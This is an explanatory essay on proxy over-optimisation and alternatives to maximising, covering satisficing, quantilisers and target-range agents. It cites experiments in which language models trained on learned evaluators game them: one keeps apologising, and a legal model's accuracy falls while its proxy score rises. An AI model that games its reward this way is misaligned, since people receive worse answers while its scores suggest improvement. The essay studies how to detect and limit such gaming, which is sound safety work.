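Suppose a city has 100 units of money to divide between play equipment and road safety. Each gives diminishing returns, and the playground's true value is the square root of the spending on play plus the square root of the spending on safety. The official's criterion includes only the play term.

| Spent on play | Spent on safety | Official's score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
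| 20 | 80 | 4.5 | 13.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 80 | 20 | 8.9 | 13.4 |
| 99 | 1 | 9.95 | 10.95 |
| 100 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

An official who starts at 20 and spends more on play improves the playground at first, then makes it worse than at the start. Moving the last unit from safety to play raises the score by 0.05 and lowers the true value by 0.95. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes this danger generally as optimisation that causes arbitrarily large losses in an omitted feature for arbitrarily small gains in the proxy.

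A proxy can fail in this way even if it tracks quality well among ordinary options. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) considers a program that produces two ordinary outputs 49 per cent of the time each, and a third 2 per cent of the time. The proxy weights quality at 0.6 and an irrelevant feature at 0.4. Suppose the outputs' qualities are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3, and only the third has the feature. Their scores are then 0.48, 0.30 and 0.58. Across the program's usual output, score and quality have a correlation of about 0.82, yet the worst output has the highest score. A developer who checked only a small sample might never see that output.

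*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) identifies a general form of this worry as a core assumption in arguments that AI is dangerous. If someone slightly alters an accurate description of human values and then optimises the world for the altered version, the result may have little value by the original one. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a result of this kind in a formal model. Unless an astronomical amount of information goes into specifying the proxy, a sufficiently capable maximiser does worse than an agent that knows nothing about the true objective. It also proves that however little information is available, some proxy will improve results if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. This supports moderate optimisation, but doesn't establish how much is moderate in a particular case.

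### Measuring over-optimisation

Developers of language models have measured this effect. They ask people to compare pairs of answers, train an evaluator to predict which answer people prefer, and train the language model to score well with that evaluator. The evaluator is a proxy for people's preferences, learned from a limited number of comparisons.

In 2023, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a fixed "gold" evaluator in place of people so they could measure the true score as well as the proxy. As they optimised the proxy harder, the gold score rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, then fell. Developers have since tried to delay the fall by retraining the proxy on new human judgements. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), this slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the one before.

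Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the peak depends on the amount of data. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons made by a large gold evaluator. Each proxy then chose the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new questions. The highest gain in the gold score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, which rises by only about 41 per cent when the number of comparisons is squared. For the smallest proxy, this curve explained 99.2 per cent of the variation and a plain logarithm explained 99.0 per cent, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the exact curve.

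In the mathematical model that Aouad and colleagues used to predict this curve, the best limit on KL divergence grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Better knowledge of what people want therefore justifies optimising harder, but only slightly. Their gold evaluator was a language model, and they have not yet tested the result with human preferences.

Other recent experiments show the fall in different kinds of training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports on models trained to satisfy written lists of criteria. On a separate medical test, the gold score peaked at 31.2 per cent at about step 240 and was lower by step 600, while the proxy climbed to 72 per cent. In a similar experiment with science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

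True performance may also start to fall almost at once. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model trained to answer legal questions. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, its proxy score rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while its accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50 to 33 per cent. In a comparison on 320 questions, training turned 141 correct answers into wrong ones and only 4 wrong answers into correct ones. The trained model's answers were longer and had more citations and legal phrases. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives a simpler example, in which an evaluator had accidentally learned to favour apologies and the model learned to keep apologising.

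These failures don't show that optimising a proxy always brings improvement followed by decline. *Optimizing the Score* summarises a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues that found four possible patterns: steady improvement, improvement followed by decline, immediate decline, and decline followed by improvement. In the last case, a cautious developer who stopped early would get a worse result than one who continued.

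The developer can't tell these patterns apart by watching the proxy, which may rise in all of them. *Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that because nobody can locate the turning point beforehand, there must be a limit on optimisation. But a limit set without knowing the turning point may lie beyond it, or so far below it that most of the possible gain is lost. A developer with an independent measure of quality can look for the turning point during training and stop there. That measure has to include what the proxy leaves out, and people's criteria may drift while they apply it. *CriticHack* (2026) reports robot experiments in which task success kept rising while a particular kind of failure became more common, so someone who checked only the success rate would have seen no reason to stop.

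### Searching for novelty

A criterion can identify the right final result and still be a poor guide to finding it. In 2011, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley published experiments in which they evolved neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. In one version, they selected the networks whose robots finished closest to the exit. In another, they ignored the exit and selected networks whose robots finished far from where earlier robots had. They also tried random selection.

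| Maze | Selecting for novelty | Selecting for closeness to the exit | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs succeeded | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | Not reported |

Novelty search was also three times as fast in the medium maze, taking 18,274 attempts on average compared with 56,334 when the experimenters selected for closeness to the exit. The hard maze had dead ends near the exit, and selecting for closeness trapped the search in them. Novelty search stopped rewarding a dead end once several robots had reached it.

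Novelty search lost this advantage when the experimenters removed two of the outer walls, because robots could then keep reaching new places in the empty space outside without learning anything about the maze. The search therefore worked only when most new behaviour was relevant to the task. It also depended on how the experimenters described behaviour. When they recorded only which of 16 large squares a robot finished in, instead of its exact position, the search took about three times as long, though it still did much better than selecting for closeness to the goal.

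Lehman and Stanley still needed an objective to recognise a successful robot, although their result is sometimes taken as an argument for giving up objectives. Novelty search also maximises a score, so it does not satisfice when choosing which networks to keep. The experiments support using a different proxy during the search while keeping a clear goal for deciding when to stop. They are less useful when nobody can state the goal, because the search may find an excellent result that nobody recognises.

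### What a satisficer would do

If maximising an incomplete criterion is risky, the obvious alternative is to require only a satisfactory score. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argues that this leaves the agent's behaviour undefined. He imagines an agent that needs an expected utility of 0.5 and can get it by pressing a button that makes a single paperclip. But the agent could also turn itself into a maximiser and then press the button, or write an enormous piece of Harry Potter fan fiction and persuade its readers to suggest creative ways of pressing it. All these plans meet the threshold, so the threshold gives the agent no reason to prefer just pressing the button.

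Simon's rule of taking the first satisfactory option would settle the choice, but the result would depend on the order of search. A person looking for a way to make a paperclip will probably think of the button first. A powerful planning program might generate plans in a very different order, and that order may have nothing to do with the plans' side effects.

To make satisficing safe, the designer must therefore specify both the threshold and a rule for choosing among acceptable options, such as the order of search. Armstrong argues that designers who want an agent to have as little impact as possible have to build that in deliberately. A low threshold helps only by admitting more harmless plans, and it also admits more harmful ones.

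### Sampling from trusted behaviour

In 2015, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI safety, proposed a more definite rule. An agent that follows it, called a quantiliser, starts with a trusted distribution of actions, such as the actions people would take and how likely they are to take each one. It ranks these actions by the stated criterion and picks at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to their trusted probabilities. If q is 1, the agent imitates the trusted distribution, and as q approaches 0 it becomes an optimiser within that distribution.

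Suppose people would choose with equal probability among 1,000 plans, one of which has a hidden cost of 1,000. Imitating them has an expected hidden cost of 1. In the worst case, the harmful plan has the highest score. If the average scores are as shown, the results are:

| q | Plans the agent may choose | Average score | Expected hidden cost | Value after the hidden cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
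| 0.1 | 100 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 25 | 100 | −75 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 26 | 1,000 | −974 |

Restricting the choice to the top fraction q makes each remaining plan at most 1/q times as likely as before. If hidden harm can't be negative, the expected hidden harm is at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution. This holds however the harm is spread among the plans, and the designer doesn't need to know what causes it. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the bound as tenfold when q is 0.1 and 100-fold when q is 0.01.

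A limit on KL divergence protects less well against a single bad action than a quantiliser does. A quantiliser with q at 0.01 has a KL divergence of at most about 4.6 from its trusted distribution. An agent constrained only by that KL limit could raise the probability of a one-in-a-million action to about 38 per cent, while the quantiliser could raise it only to one in 10,000. This is because the KL limit restricts the average departure from trusted behaviour, while the quantiliser's bound applies to every action separately.

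The designer still has to choose q. In the table, q = 0.1 gives the best guaranteed value. But if the trusted plans had an expected hidden cost of 2 instead of 1, the guarantees in the first two rows would be 8 and 0, and imitation would be better. To choose q, the designer therefore needs a rough idea of how much hidden cost trusted behaviour carries, which is hard to estimate because it is hidden.

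Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, considered unstated effects that may be good as well as bad. Suppose one trusted plan has an unstated benefit of 1,000 and another an unstated harm of 1,000. Their average unstated effect is zero, but a quantiliser may drop the first plan and keep the second. If unstated benefits and harms are both unlimited, only exact imitation has a guarantee. If benefits are unlimited but harms are not, either imitation or full optimisation has the best guarantee. Quantilising is best when unstated effects can be very bad but not very good.

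Carey also tested quantilisers on three simple games, using proxies that he knew to be flawed. In one, the proxy rewarded a simulated one-legged robot for leaning forward, which an optimiser achieved by falling over. The quantilisers beat the optimisers in all three games. But only one quantiliser, with q at 0.01 in the robot game, did substantially better than imitating all the human demonstrations. In the other two games, quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation. The theory gave quantilisers a guarantee only in video pinball, where they failed to beat imitation. Carey notes that the guarantee did not strictly apply to his programs, because they had only a sample of human play and learned to copy it imperfectly. The experiments support avoiding full optimisation more clearly than they support quantilising.

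Repeated choices weaken the bound. An agent that quantilises each of ten successive actions with q at 0.1 can make a particular sequence up to ten billion times as likely as it is under the trusted distribution of actions, so a sequence that people would almost never carry out may become common. The designer could quantilise whole plans instead, but would need a trusted distribution of whole plans.

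The most serious objection is that the trusted distribution is itself a criterion. An action that people never take has zero probability, so the quantiliser treats it as forbidden, and it treats rare actions as suspect. *When to use quantilization* lists the conditions the method needs. Everything important must be in either the stated criterion or the demonstrations, a moderate improvement on human performance must be enough, and the agent must not make rare hidden benefits less common. The stated criterion must also separate good actions from ordinary ones well enough to justify departing from imitation.

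### Aiming for a range

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer, Heitzig et al., 2024) describes an agent that aims for results that fall, on average, within a target range, rather than maximising anything. For example, someone could ask it to buy a total of ten apples and oranges for no more than €1 each. The agent never combines the quantities of fruit and money into a single score.

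Suppose the algorithm has only one quantity to consider, a fishing crew's catch for the season, and the crew wants the expected catch to be between 100 and 120 tonnes.

1. The agent works backwards from the end of the season to find the smallest and largest expected totals that each action could lead to. Fishing offshore today could lead to anything from 130 to 180 tonnes, and fishing near the shore to anything from 40 to 90.
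2. It picks an action by whatever rule the designer likes. Suppose it picks offshore fishing. The target of 100 to 120 is out of reach, so the agent shifts it upwards by the smallest amount that makes it achievable, to 130 to 150.
3. It picks a second action that errs in the other direction. For fishing near the shore, it shifts the target down to 70 to 90.
4. It chooses between the two at random, with probabilities that bring the average back within the original target. Here each has a probability of one half. If several mixtures would work, it makes the first action as likely as possible.
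5. After acting, it sets a new target for the rest of the season and repeats the process.

The new target depends on what happened. Suppose the crew goes offshore, where a calm day yields 100 tonnes and a rough one yields 40, with equal probability. In the rest of the season, the crew can catch between 50 and 100 tonnes after a calm day and between 70 and 120 after a rough one. The offshore target of 130 to 150 is centred a fifth of the way up the offshore range, so the agent centres each new target a fifth of the way up the range that remains. It aims for another 50 to 70 tonnes after a calm day and 70 to 90 after a rough one. The season's total will then be 150 to 170 or 110 to 130, which averages to the offshore target of 130 to 150. If a target of the original width would not fit within the achievable range, the agent shrinks it.

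With several quantities, the target becomes a region instead of an interval, and the agent shifts and shrinks it in the same way. The exact region of achievable results could be hard to find, so the agent approximates it with one more reference policy than there are quantities. Dima and colleagues proved that this approximation keeps the target achievable at every step. The computation grows in proportion to the number of possible transitions between situations and only polynomially with the number of quantities.

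An agent with the target "at least 100 tonnes" starts as a kind of satisficer. But as its targets narrow, they may eventually exclude the highest achievable results, so it avoids maximising more often than an ordinary satisficer would. The designer can also use the free choice in the second step to answer Armstrong's objection, by favouring actions that resemble a trusted policy, keep the results predictable, or avoid situations from which the agent could cause a great deal of disorder. Dima and colleagues advise against maximising any of these safety measures, since they too may be incomplete, and suggest using them to make some actions more likely than others.

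The algorithm assumes that the designer has an accurate model of a finite environment that never returns to an earlier situation. The designer must also choose the quantities, a target that the agent can achieve, and the rule for picking actions. Dima and colleagues suggest that the agent could learn some of the required values by trial and error, and report encouraging early results for a single quantity. Their main numerical experiments measured how quickly the algorithm finds its reference policies, and did not test whether the agent does less harm than a maximiser.

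Meeting a target on average may also be a weak guarantee. An even chance of catching 220 tonnes or nothing averages 110, which is within the crew's target, but catching 220 may ruin the lake and catching nothing may ruin the crew. Dima and colleagues propose favouring actions with less variable results, which would help if the designer knew how much variation was acceptable. More seriously, an action can keep every listed quantity within its target and still do terrible damage to something nobody listed. Only the rule for picking actions could prevent this, which makes much of the agent's safety depend on that rule's own criteria.

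### Choosing whom to trust

Somebody has to supply the threshold, trusted distribution or target range, so all of these methods still involve the difficulty of deciding what is good. To set a threshold or a range, the designer has to name the quantity it applies to, but a trusted distribution can come from a record of what people did, and so can reflect criteria that nobody has stated. For example, people trying to get rid of rats hardly ever burn their houses down, so a quantiliser that learned from them would hardly ever do so either, even if its stated criterion counted only rats.

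This advantage depends on the past being a good guide to the present. If pike reach the town's lake, the crew should catch everything at once. Past crews almost never did that, because it would have destroyed the stock. A quantiliser that learned from them would be very unlikely to do it now, however highly its criterion ranked the larger catch. The bound that protects the town from strange and harmful plans also makes the agent unlikely to choose a strange plan when it is the right one. To let the agent adapt, somebody has to decide that the old record no longer applies and find people whose behaviour is a better guide.
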